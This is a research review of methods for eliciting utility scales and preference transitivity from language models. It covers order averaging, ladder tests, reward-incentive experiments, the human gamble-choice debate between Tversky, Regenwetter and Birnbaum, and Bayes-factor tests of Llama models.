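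The broadest test of neutral answers concerns abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. *Mind the Gap* let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when they compared two values, and they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. The researchers then ranked the values using only the decisive answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.7 with the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. The correlation was only about 0.2 when the model also had to choose a value in each abstract comparison. Many of those forced answers were evidently too weak to predict its choices in the dilemmas.

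When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, however, many models gave so few decisive answers that the correlation dropped to around zero or below. Researchers who want a complete ranking may therefore have to force some choices, but they can first offer a neutral answer to see which comparisons the model decides without being forced.

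## Two 2026 tests of scales that already fit well after order averaging

High held-out accuracy shows only that a utility scale predicts new choices of the kind used to fit it. Two studies from 2026 kept Mazeika and colleagues' forced choice and their averaging over both orders. One tested the resulting preferences by changing the outcomes in small steps, and the other by offering the outcomes as rewards. Neither study compared its results with and without the averaging, so they can't show that averaging caused the failures they found.

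### Seven versions of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property, such as the severity of a recession. Each original and its six variants form a ladder from least to most choiceworthy. GPT-5.5 then compared the statements in pairs and ranked all seven. The researchers kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

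They compared every statement on a ladder with the same 30 outside statements, ten times in each order. Each outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each statement on the ladder, and each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

On a Bradley–Terry scale, every curve must pass, because the outside statement's score is fixed and a higher score for the ladder statement always means a higher win rate. This rule also holds for a Thurstone scale with one shared variance but, like strong transitivity, it can fail when each statement has its own variance. Suppose the outside statement has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the fourth ladder statement has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the fifth has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The fourth then beats the outside statement 99% of the time, and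 the fifth only 72%. A fall in the win rate contradicts a scale with separate variances only if it goes from above one half to below it.

When the models compared two statements from the same ladder, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Their choices followed the ladder's order much less reliably when they compared its statements with outside statements.

| Model | Higher statement chosen in direct comparisons | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend |
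|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning | 97.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
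| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |

Across 16 configurations of ten models, 59.5% of curves passed. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but hurt GLM-4.5. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues count this against the claim that coherence grows with capability.

Flat curves also pass, so the pass rate doesn't measure coherence alone. If an outside statement beats all seven versions every time, the curve is flat and doesn't show how the model ranks the versions. With reasoning on, at least 22% of Opus 4.6's curves passed without a significant upward trend. Some of its lead may therefore come from outside statements that always won or always lost.

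Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts answers from a statement's place on the ladder and the identity of its opponent. They scored it on held-out pairs by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen win gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss. The average AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the places on the ladder. The models' choices clearly depended on a statement's place on the ladder, even though many curves fell at some point along it.

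A scale can easily predict well even when the curve fails. If the win rates were 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.90, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.98, the curve would fall twice, but a scale that places the outside statement between the third and fourth versions would predict all seven winners, giving a held-out accuracy of 100%.

### Why a win rate might fall

Averaging over the two orders cannot have created these failures. If the win rate never falls in either order, the average never falls either, provided that both orders count equally at every step. So every curve that failed must fall in at least one order. Condorcet's paradox can arise only when contexts disagree, because averaging preserves any ranking on which all contexts agree.

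Averaging can hide failures, though. In this constructed example, a model compares the seven versions with one outside statement under three wordings.

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The curve falls once under each wording, but the average curve passes the test. Ajayi and colleagues averaged only over order, which can hide failures in the same way on a smaller scale. So the share of comparisons that pass in both orders can be lower than the reported 59.5%, but not higher.

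Noise could account for some of the failures. The paper's example of a passing curve is 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If these were the true win rates and the 20 answers were independent draws, the observed curve would fall at some point more than half the time. But the researchers set the temperature to zero, so sampling noise should be small, and 20 answers carry little more information than one answer per order. The failures are therefore harder to attribute to chance, but the test for an upward trend is too lenient because it treats all 20 answers as independent. The paper's appendix defines two checks for noise, one based on resampling and one that counts only statistically significant falls, but the results tables include neither.

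Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures are not noise because they cluster by topic. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. But noise could also vary by topic, since a model's answers vary more when two options are close. The comparison also uses only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom.

A position effect that varies from step to step is another possible cause. Suppose a model chooses the fourth version over the outside statement in both orders, but picks whichever option comes first when the fifth version replaces the fourth. The win rate falls from 1.00 to 0.50, although the model may still prefer the fifth version to the fourth. A position effect that adds the same amount to every choice would not cause this.

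Some ladders may also be faulty. In one check, GPT-5.5 looked for unintended changes between neighbouring statements, and only 9 of the 146 ladders passed at every step. The researchers kept ladders with inconclusive results if they passed the other checks. They acknowledge that models may not be able to tell some neighbouring statements apart.

Finally, the models' ranking of the seven versions may be real but hold only when they compare the versions directly. In a direct comparison, the two statements differ in one property, so the better one is obvious. Against an unrelated outcome, the model must weigh different kinds of things, and a small improvement may matter less than another detail of the wording. The near-perfect results in direct comparisons favour this explanation, but they don't rule out position effects or noise in the harder comparisons.

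### Highly ranked outcomes as rewards

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. The researchers fitted a separate scale for each of seven models in each of four domains: people of different religions saved, animals saved, people from different countries saved, and political policies. Held-out accuracy across the 28 scales averaged 0.944 and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000.

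The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Paired prompts differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the two pieces of work in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

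The design produced 8,400 pairs, and the judges called more than half of them ties. The table gives the win rates for the remaining pairs and the results of three further comparisons.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked reward against low-ranked reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
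| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful reward against no reward | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for the highly ranked reward, while effort instructions improved the work in 25. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays made no difference. The gains from effort instructions indicate that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect the improvement.

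The effort instruction is an imperfect comparison because it asks directly for better work, whereas a reward only gives a reason for it. The harmful rewards, such as funding for bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, are closer to the main test. They lowered quality, so the models responded to the text about the sponsor. But the drop may reflect training against helping with harmful projects more than the preferences that a utility scale measures. A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the study, suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful rewards appeared in the same scenario and that the models rarely expressed such doubts in their written reasoning.

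The one apparent exception was the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, where the highly ranked reward won 57.3% of the time. According to the blog post, this came entirely from the policy domain and seemed to reflect worse work for low-ranked policies rather than better work for highly ranked ones. Five of the seven models ranked a nationwide abortion ban last.

Noise in the utility scales is unlikely to explain the overall result, because the fitted utilities within each religion, species or country rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. This is compatible with the many failed curves on the ladders. A fitted utility combines comparisons with many opponents, so it can rise steadily even if the win rate against one of them falls. Numbers are also easier to compare than descriptions.

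Blended contexts are an unlikely explanation too. In the religion domain, every model's three highest-ranked outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three lowest saved one. Averaging over order surely did not create that preference, yet models wrote no better for rewards like these than for no reward. The numbers of people saved also help explain why held-out accuracy was higher for religions (0.986) than for policies (0.921), since a scale that always ranks saving 1,000 people above saving one gets many pairs right, however it ranks the religions.

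The result fits best with a scale that is real but applies only to certain kinds of question. A model can consistently choose the better outcome without working harder on a task that would bring it about. Finer differences, such as those between religions when the numbers saved are equal, could still be partly an artefact of order averaging.

### How far elicited preferences carry over

Preferences do carry over to some other questions. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five unnamed frontier models choose between 72 entities that a user might donate to. Rankings from these choices correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with rankings from the models' donation advice. The models also refused more often to advise on entities they ranked low.

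The effect on performance was much weaker. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. No effect appeared on longer tasks that required tools, though these tests included too few entities to detect a small one.

Slama and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence that averaging over order does little harm. They asked the models to rank 36 entities in a single response, without forced choices between two options. These rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those from pooled forced choices. If averaging had created the broad order of the pooled rankings, we would not expect the direct rankings to match it. Some close pairs could still be in the wrong order.

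*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar link, but only one of its two measures used forced choices. Models rated their motivation for tasks one at a time, and in separate sessions they chose one of two tasks and carried it out. The chosen task was rated 12 points higher on average. When a reader raised this result under the blog post, the researchers replied that a model's liking for a task may be a prediction of how well it will do, whereas their own experiment kept the task fixed and varied only the reward.

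Preferences measured in one strategic setting may also predict behaviour in another better than questionnaires do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied three games in which a player's own payoff can conflict with the good of the group or the environment. Preferences from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict choices in the games, but models fitted to behaviour in one game helped predict choices in the others. The models also allow for limited planning and repeated habits, since a selfish move may come from a failure to look ahead.

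### What a rerun by order and by wording would add

The first step for the ladders would be to compute the curves separately for each order. If the win rate falls at the same step in both orders, position cannot be the whole explanation. If it falls in only one, a position effect that varies between statements becomes more likely. The researchers kept individual responses in both orders for the reasoning runs, so they could make this comparison there without asking new questions.

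They could then repeat the test under several wordings. A fall at the same step under every wording points to a stable inconsistency or a faulty ladder, while one that moves between steps, as in the example with three wordings, points to quirks of phrasing that pooling would hide. The published comparison of reasoning and no reasoning can't show which explanation is right, because each mode used only one wording and the two prompts differed. Repeating the same prompt at a temperature above zero would give a better estimate of noise.

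For the rewards, the researchers could fit a separate scale to each presentation order and each wording, then use only pairs of rewards that rank the same way on every scale. If these pairs still had no effect on quality, unstable rankings could not explain the result. Large changes are unlikely, because the rewards came from opposite ends of the scale. Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 for human-life outcomes between the least similar task framings. Even at that correlation, a typical pair from the top and bottom thirds would swap places only about 6% of the time if utilities are normally distributed.

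A more direct test would ask the models to choose between the two rewards inside the competition prompt, just before they write. If they chose the same reward as in the bare question and still wrote equally well for both, they would be preferring one outcome without working harder for it. If their choices changed, the original scale would have been the wrong one for the task. Pairs of rewards that save equal numbers of people from different countries would be especially useful, because their ranking depends on the small differences that averaging is most likely to distort.

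## Repeated gamble choices in people: many rankings or none

Psychologists faced the pooling problem long before anyone fitted utility scales to language models. People who answer the same question twice often change their answer, so researchers who study one person's preferences repeat each question and work with proportions. Those proportions may come from one ranking, several rankings, or preferences that no ranking can represent. Researchers have long disagreed about which is the case, and most of the evidence they argue over comes from choices between small gambles.

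### One person's criteria as voters

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations no utility scale can represent people's preferences, even approximately. A scale requires transitive preferences, and May expected cycles when people judge options by numerous criteria. Suppose someone compares three flats by rent, size and location, and always prefers the flat that is better on two of the three. If the flats rank A, B, C on rent, B, C, A on size, and C, A, B on location, the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is the same cycle as in Condorcet's voting paradox, with criteria in place of voters.

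May had people choose between options that differed on several attributes, and some of the choices formed cycles. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) describes this as an empirical study of Condorcet's thought experiment. Each person compared each pair only once, so the cycles cannot come from averaging over occasions. Some could be slips, though. A person with a firm ranking of three options who errs on 10% of questions produces a cycle 9% of the time. Repeating the questions would separate slips from stable preferences, but the researcher must then decide how to combine the answers.

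### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, did repeat the questions, using gambles designed to produce a particular cycle. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the next four raised the chance by one twenty-fourth and cut the prize by $0.25, so the fifth offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and the fifth and take the better odds.

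Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned toward this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By this rule, six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, yet chose the first gamble over the fifth only 15% of the time.

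In an interview afterwards, a student described exactly the rule that Tversky had in mind. When asked, the student did not think the rule could lead to intransitive choices but was not sure. Tversky concluded that inconsistency alone could not explain violations of weak transitivity.

### A person whose ranking changes

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) disagreed in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They describe an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearest of three meeting places. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking by distance changes. Over many weeks her majority choices form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, although she had a clear ranking on every occasion.

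Their alternative to Tversky's rule is a mixture of rankings, in which each answer follows a ranking drawn at random:

P(x over y) = total probability of the rankings that put x above y

This model allows any set of rankings with any probabilities, but it still restricts the proportions. Take three options and score each ranking by adding 1 if A is above B, adding 1 if B is above C, and subtracting 1 if A is above C. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB score 1, and the other three score 0. The average score over any mixture therefore lies between 0 and 1, which gives

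P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The lower limit of 0 is the same inequality with A and C exchanged. Five options form ten triples, which give 20 inequalities. For up to five options, any table of proportions that satisfies all the inequalities could have come from a mixture of rankings. With six or more, a table can satisfy them all and still not fit any mixture.

The inequality can fail even when weak transitivity holds. In the same story, another academic chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices are transitive, but the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If this person always chose according to a ranking, even one that changed often, they would choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

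Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models always satisfy the inequality. Both can be described as drawing a utility for every option at once. Each draw puts the options in order, so the choice proportions are those of a mixture of rankings. A pooled table that truly violates the inequality therefore rules out a Thurstone scale, even one with separate variances, whereas a violation of strong transitivity does not rule out a scale with separate variances. But the same argument means that a mixture of rankings can reproduce any table that a Thurstone scale fits perfectly.

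### How many people fit a mixture

Six of Tversky's eight students had proportions outside the limits, but Regenwetter and colleagues found only one significant violation. The student who chose the first gamble over the fifth 15% of the time chose the first over the third 70% of the time and the third over the fifth 60% of the time. A mixture of rankings with those last two proportions would put the first above the fifth at least 30% of the time, or six times in 20. The student chose the first over the fifth three times, and chance could easily explain the difference.

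The significant violation was much larger. That student chose the fourth gamble over the fifth all 20 times and the first over the fourth 12 times. The student should then have chosen the first over the fifth about 12 times or more, but did so only five times. Because Tversky had picked eight of 18 students for their apparent intransitivity, Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that this one violation may be a false positive.

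Tversky's significance tests were also flawed, because they relied on a standard distribution that does not apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of the violations of weak transitivity remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusions, but none of the models it compared was a mixture of rankings.

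Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles within three sets of five, with unrelated choices in between to make earlier answers harder to remember.

| Gambles | Students outside the limits | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, with prizes in 2007 dollars | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Cash prizes, equal expected values | 8 of 18 | 1 |
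| Prizes such as coffees and film rentals | 6 of 18 | 0 |

Both significant violations came from the same student. In these results, 36 of the 54 sets of choices satisfied every inequality, although the paper's text gives the number as 23. In the team's reanalysis of earlier experiments with many repetitions, none of five people violated the model significantly, but four of 12 birds did.

The test can detect violations of the limits. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 random tables outside the limits, with 20 answers per pair, and the test rejected 76.6% of them. But it can't distinguish orderly preferences from no preferences, because someone who flips a coin for every answer also passes.

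Students could pass the test and still produce many cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's first answers to all ten pairs, then the second answers, and so on, and counted cycles in the 20 groups. Coin flips would give about 50 cycles on average. Students who passed had between 0 and 55, while the two who violated the test significantly had 29 and 46. The researchers take this as evidence against counting cycles, because under their model the answers in one group come from different rankings. That is right if the ranking changes with every question, but if it lasts for a whole group of questions, the groups contain evidence that the proportions leave out.

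### Cycles that pass the test

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) bases his objection on such groups. He considers an experiment in which a person answers every question once per block, with other questions in between. The table compares two of his hypothetical people after 100 blocks.

| Answers in one block | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking ABC | 33 | 0 |
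| Ranking CAB | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking BCA | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Pooled: A over B** | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| **Pooled: B over C** | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| **Pooled: C over A** | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Person 1 is transitive in every block and Person 2 in none, but their pooled proportions are almost identical. Both satisfy the inequality, with a left side of 1.00 for Person 1 and 0.98 for Person 2.

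Person 2 passes because the inequality restricts only the average score. By the scoring in the derivation, the first cycle scores 2 and the reverse cycle scores −1, and no ranking can have either score. Person 2's average, however, is 0.66 × 2 − 0.34 = 0.98. A mixture of the two cycles passes whenever neither makes up more than two thirds of the blocks.

A mixture with only one cycle can also pass. This case matters because a person who alternates between opposite cycles may seem contrived, and Tversky's theory predicts a cycle in one direction only. If the first cycle appears in half of the blocks and the person ranks the options CBA in the rest, the average score is exactly 1. Regenwetter and colleagues had conceded that a mixture of intransitive preferences might account for their data.

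### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum prefers a model in which people hold one set of preferences throughout a block but sometimes make errors, such as misreading a gamble, misremembering it or pressing the wrong button. The preferences can change between blocks and need not be transitive.

To estimate the error rate, the researcher asks each question twice per block. Suppose the person truly prefers x to y in a share p of the blocks and errs with probability e on each answer. Then

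P(x both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(two different answers) = 2e(1 − e)

If the two answers differ in 18% of blocks, the error rate is 10%. A researcher who finds people choosing a plainly worse gamble 10% of the time can attribute those choices to error. Under a model that mixes rankings but doesn't allow for errors, they would have to be preferences. Birnbaum therefore considers that model too strict about errors as well as too lenient about cycles.

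Three questions have eight possible sets of answers, and the model predicts how often each should occur. A person's answers can form a cycle because their preferences are cyclic and they made no error, or because they have a ranking and an error made their answers cyclic. The fit estimates how often the person held each set of preferences.

One of Birnbaum's constructed examples shows how errors can hide a violation. In 200 blocks, a person chooses A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 59.5%. The left side of the inequality is 0.99, so the data satisfy it. But all three of these choices, which form a cycle, appear together in 71 blocks, when independent answers would produce about 55. The true-and-error model fits almost perfectly if the person truly has this cycle in 66% of blocks and the ranking ACB in 34%, with an error rate of about 20% on each question. Birnbaum found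 no mixture of rankings that fits acceptably, even allowing for errors.

Without the errors, the left side would be 1.32 and the person would clearly fail. The errors pull every proportion toward one half and bring the table within the limits. Averaging a language model's answers over option order can make the inequality easier to satisfy in the same way.

### Whether the answers are independent

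Regenwetter and colleagues' test assumes that every answer comes from a new, independent draw. If people instead keep a ranking for a while and then change it, answers given close together should agree more than answers given far apart. Birnbaum checked this in Regenwetter and colleagues' data by comparing all 190 pairs of each student's 20 repetitions. For 15 of the 18 students, agreement declined as the repetitions grew further apart. If increases and declines were equally likely, 15 or more declines would occur only 0.4% of the time.

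In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) added a second statistic, the variance in the number of answers that change between two repetitions. Someone who switches between opposite rankings gives nearly the same answers in some pairs of repetitions and nearly opposite ones in others, so the variance is high. If the person drew a new ranking for every answer, the number of changes would vary much less.

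Independence is even less plausible for answers pooled over people. Cattelan warns in her review that several comparisons by the same person may be related, and Birnbaum's reanalysis of a 2007 experiment found that they were. For one pair of gambles, 327 people made the same choice twice. If their two answers were independent, about 143 people should have picked the safer gamble both times, but 181 did. The true-and-error model fitted the answers for all ten pairs of gambles, while independence failed for every pair. This is strong evidence that people differ from one another in stable ways, but only indirect evidence about whether one person's ranking changes.

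### The reply and later evidence

In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum (2013) recounts the reply from Regenwetter's side that analysing whole sets of answers takes far more data. This is a real difficulty in practice, because five gambles give ten pairs and 1,024 possible sets of answers, and 20 repetitions cannot show how often each set occurs.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, also criticized the new tests of independence. They argued that the false-positive rate of Birnbaum's statistics was unknown and that the results did not replicate within the same participant. Birnbaum had cited an earlier test with known properties but had not used it. These are serious objections to his evidence that people's answers depend on one another, but they do not solve the problems with the pooled test. According to Birnbaum, Cha and colleagues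 conceded that methods based on proportions misdiagnose his constructed examples.

The two sides disagreed much more about method than about how people choose. Birnbaum found very little evidence in the 2011 data for the intransitivity that Tversky had reported, and thought that most students followed a single transitive order with errors. In the 2007 experiment, he and Gutierrez estimated that only 1% of people were truly intransitive on the three gambles they analysed this way.

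Whole sets of choices can add evidence that pooled percentages miss, as with one student in the 2011 data. Among four of Tversky's gambles, the student took the larger prize in 80%, 85% and 90% of choices between neighbours, but took the better odds in 80% of choices between the two extremes. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.09. Birnbaum found that the student had made all four of these choices, which form a cycle, together in 12 of the 20 repetitions. If each answer came from an independently drawn ranking, the cycle would appear in at most 31.6% of repetitions, or about six, and the probability of 12 or more would be 0.008. Birnbaum warns that the result may not be real, because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five. The student was also only one of 18.

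Later experiments have mostly gone against Tversky. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications in which the early ones supported him but more recent research cast doubt on the evidence. *Risky decision making*, a later paper on violations of transitivity, notes that several attempts failed to reproduce his pattern and that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced his original data.

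Failing to find intransitivity is weaker than finding evidence of transitivity. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, makes this point and reverses the usual test, so that researchers must reject the hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails. At the 5% level, with 20 answers per pair, the top option in every triple would have to beat the bottom one at least 15 times. Many of the middling proportions in these experiments would not meet that standard. The test also uses only pooled proportions, so it can establish transitive majorities but not transitive preferences within each block.

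Fosgerau and Rehbeck identify another limit on what researchers can infer from choice proportions. They prove that a large class of intransitive models, in which raising an option's value makes people choose it more often, gives the same choice probabilities as models of transitive but variable choice. They suggest decision times or brain imaging as additional evidence. The theorem covers only choice probabilities, so it leaves open how much researchers could learn from which answers occur together.

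### Recording whole sets of answers

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) later tested language models on Tversky's gambles in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. Birnbaum's advice is easier to follow with such models. He had to assume that a person's preferences stay fixed during a block, because nobody can observe when they change. A researcher who questions a language model sets the wording, order and labels, can save them with every answer, and can then treat each combination of them as a block.

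For any three options, the researcher needs to ask all three questions that compare a pair of them in the same context, each at least twice. The repeats must keep the options in the same order. If the researcher swapped them, a position effect would make the two answers differ, and the true-and-error model would count the difference as random error.

When each question starts a new conversation, only the context links the answers. If a model's preferences also varied from one conversation to the next, say because it reasoned differently each time, separate conversations would hide this. Asking all three questions in one conversation would reveal it, but the model could then adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones.

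No study could examine every possible set of answers for 500 outcomes, but a sample of triples of outcomes would be enough to estimate how common cycles are within contexts. Testing 200 triples, with five wordings in both orders and two answers to each question, would take 12,000 answers. Mazeika and colleagues collected about 179,000 answers for each model's utility scale.

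## Llama models and the same gambles: transitivity after merging two orders

In 2025, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober tested ten of Meta's Llama models on Tversky's gambles and found the models' choices largely transitive. But the researchers combined both orders of each question before testing for transitivity, so a model might have passed without comparing the gambles at all. The models are now several generations old, but the same concern applies to newer ones.

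### Sixty thousand choices

The ten models came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 series and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Five were base models, trained only to continue text. The other five were chat or instruct versions of the same models, trained further to follow instructions.

Each model chose between pairs of gambles from the same set. There were five sets of five gambles, three sets from Tversky and two from a later experiment with people. The researchers wrote every question in six formats. The chance of winning was a fraction or a percentage, and the prize was a bare number, a number followed by "dollars", or a number with a dollar sign. They asked about every pair in both orders and repeated each question with ten random seeds, which determine the random part of a model's answer. This gave 60,000 choices.

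The model answered each question with no record of its earlier answers. It had to complete the words "I choose Gamble" with a single token, because some base models otherwise rambled, including one that chose gamble 1, then gamble 2, then neither.

Song and colleagues analysed each model, gamble set and format separately, but pooled the answers from the two orders. Each pair of gambles therefore had 20 choices, ten per order. They used Bayes factors to test each of the 300 tables for weak stochastic transitivity and for a mixture of rankings. Each Bayes factor compares one of these conditions on the choice proportions with a model that allows any proportions. Values above 1 favour the condition, and the researchers counted values below 0.316 as failures.

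Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 were failures, ten for the mixture of rankings and one for weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. For the base models, the mixture of rankings consistently had the higher Bayes factor. Llama 3 70B Instruct was the only model whose results did not generally favour it.

### How a model that ignores the gambles would score

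Suppose a model always picks the gamble listed first. After merging the two orders, every gamble wins 10 of its 20 comparisons with every other gamble. The calculation below gives the Bayes factors for this hypothetical model, not for the Llama models.

The usual method first treats every table of proportions as equally likely. The Bayes factor is then the probability, given the answers, that the true proportions meet the condition, divided by the share of all possible tables that meet it. With five gambles, about 5% of tables fit a mixture of rankings, so the Bayes factor for a mixture cannot exceed about 20. Weak transitivity depends only on which gamble wins each of the ten pairs. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of winners, 120 follow a ranking, so the Bayes factor for weak transitivity cannot exceed 1,024/120 = 8.53.

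A table full of halves is at the centre of the region that the mixture allows. For any three gambles,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) = 0.5

which is midway between the limits of 0 and 1. After ten wins in 20, each true proportion is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the sum above has one of about 0.18. Both limits are 2.8 standard deviations away. The probability that all ten triples of gambles stay within them is about 0.95, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

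The answers provide no evidence for or against weak transitivity. The two gambles in each pair are equally likely to be the true winner, so all 1,024 patterns remain equally likely and the Bayes factor is exactly 1.

| Hypothetical model | Mixture of rankings | Weak transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first gamble | 19 | 1 |
| Flips a coin for every answer | about 13 on average | 1 on average |
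| Follows one ranking in 14 of 20 answers per pair | about 15 | about 7 |
| Always follows one ranking | below 8 | 8.5 |

The model whose choices don't depend on the gambles gets more than twice the mixture score of the model whose choices follow a ranking perfectly. This is because perfect consistency puts the proportions at a corner of the allowed region, where even slight uncertainty about them crosses the boundary.

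Experiments with people produce scores in the same range. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed 30 people's choices among five gambles, again with 20 answers per pair. The highest mixture factor was 19.54, and several people reached the maximum of 8.53 for weak transitivity. One person scored 11.21 for the mixture and 1.44 for weak transitivity, though coin flips could also produce scores like these. Brown and colleagues classified this person's preferences as a mixture of rankings, whereas the brain-imaging study had classified the person as intransitive.

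A base model that always picked the first gamble would never fail either test, and the mixture would always have the higher factor. Song and colleagues report this pattern for base models, but a model that follows one ranking with frequent errors, or one that actually switches between rankings, would also produce it. The good fit to a mixture is therefore weak evidence about how the base models chose.

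By the same calculation, a model needs strong, conflicting preferences to fail clearly. Only chat and instruct models failed, and the base models may have passed because their preferences were too weak, or too obscured by position, to conflict. Song and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning may have made the chat and instruct models' answers more variable, but more random answers would move the proportions toward one half, which makes failure less likely.

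### Whether the Llama models answered by position

Some small models answer almost entirely by position. Reusens and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first hotel room. *Llama 3.2 1B has non-transitive preferences*, a set of informal slides by Ensign, reports that when the even smaller 1B model chose which of two prompts to answer, it almost always preferred the second, while larger Llama models behaved very differently. GPT-4.1 mini also always picked the option listed first in a test of whether models could match ideal choice probabilities, reported in *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*.

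Ensign averaged the model's probabilities over both orders and still found a cycle. The small leanings that remain after averaging out a strong position effect can be inconsistent with one another. Song and colleagues' test would probably miss such a cycle, because 20 answers are too few to distinguish a proportion of 0.52 from one of 0.48.

The paper does not report choices by order. Its example of the merged data gives counts of 20, 10, 16 and 12 for one pair of gambles, each from a different model. If these are real results, the first model cannot have answered by position on that pair, but the second may have. The study's public materials do not appear to show choices by order either. *LLM Decision Benchmark python and matlab code* (Jennings, 2025) provides code and inputs for repeating the experiment, but its catalogue entry does not mention the models' recorded choices. Other researchers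 could rerun the questions, because the models are open-weight and the paper lists their exact versions.

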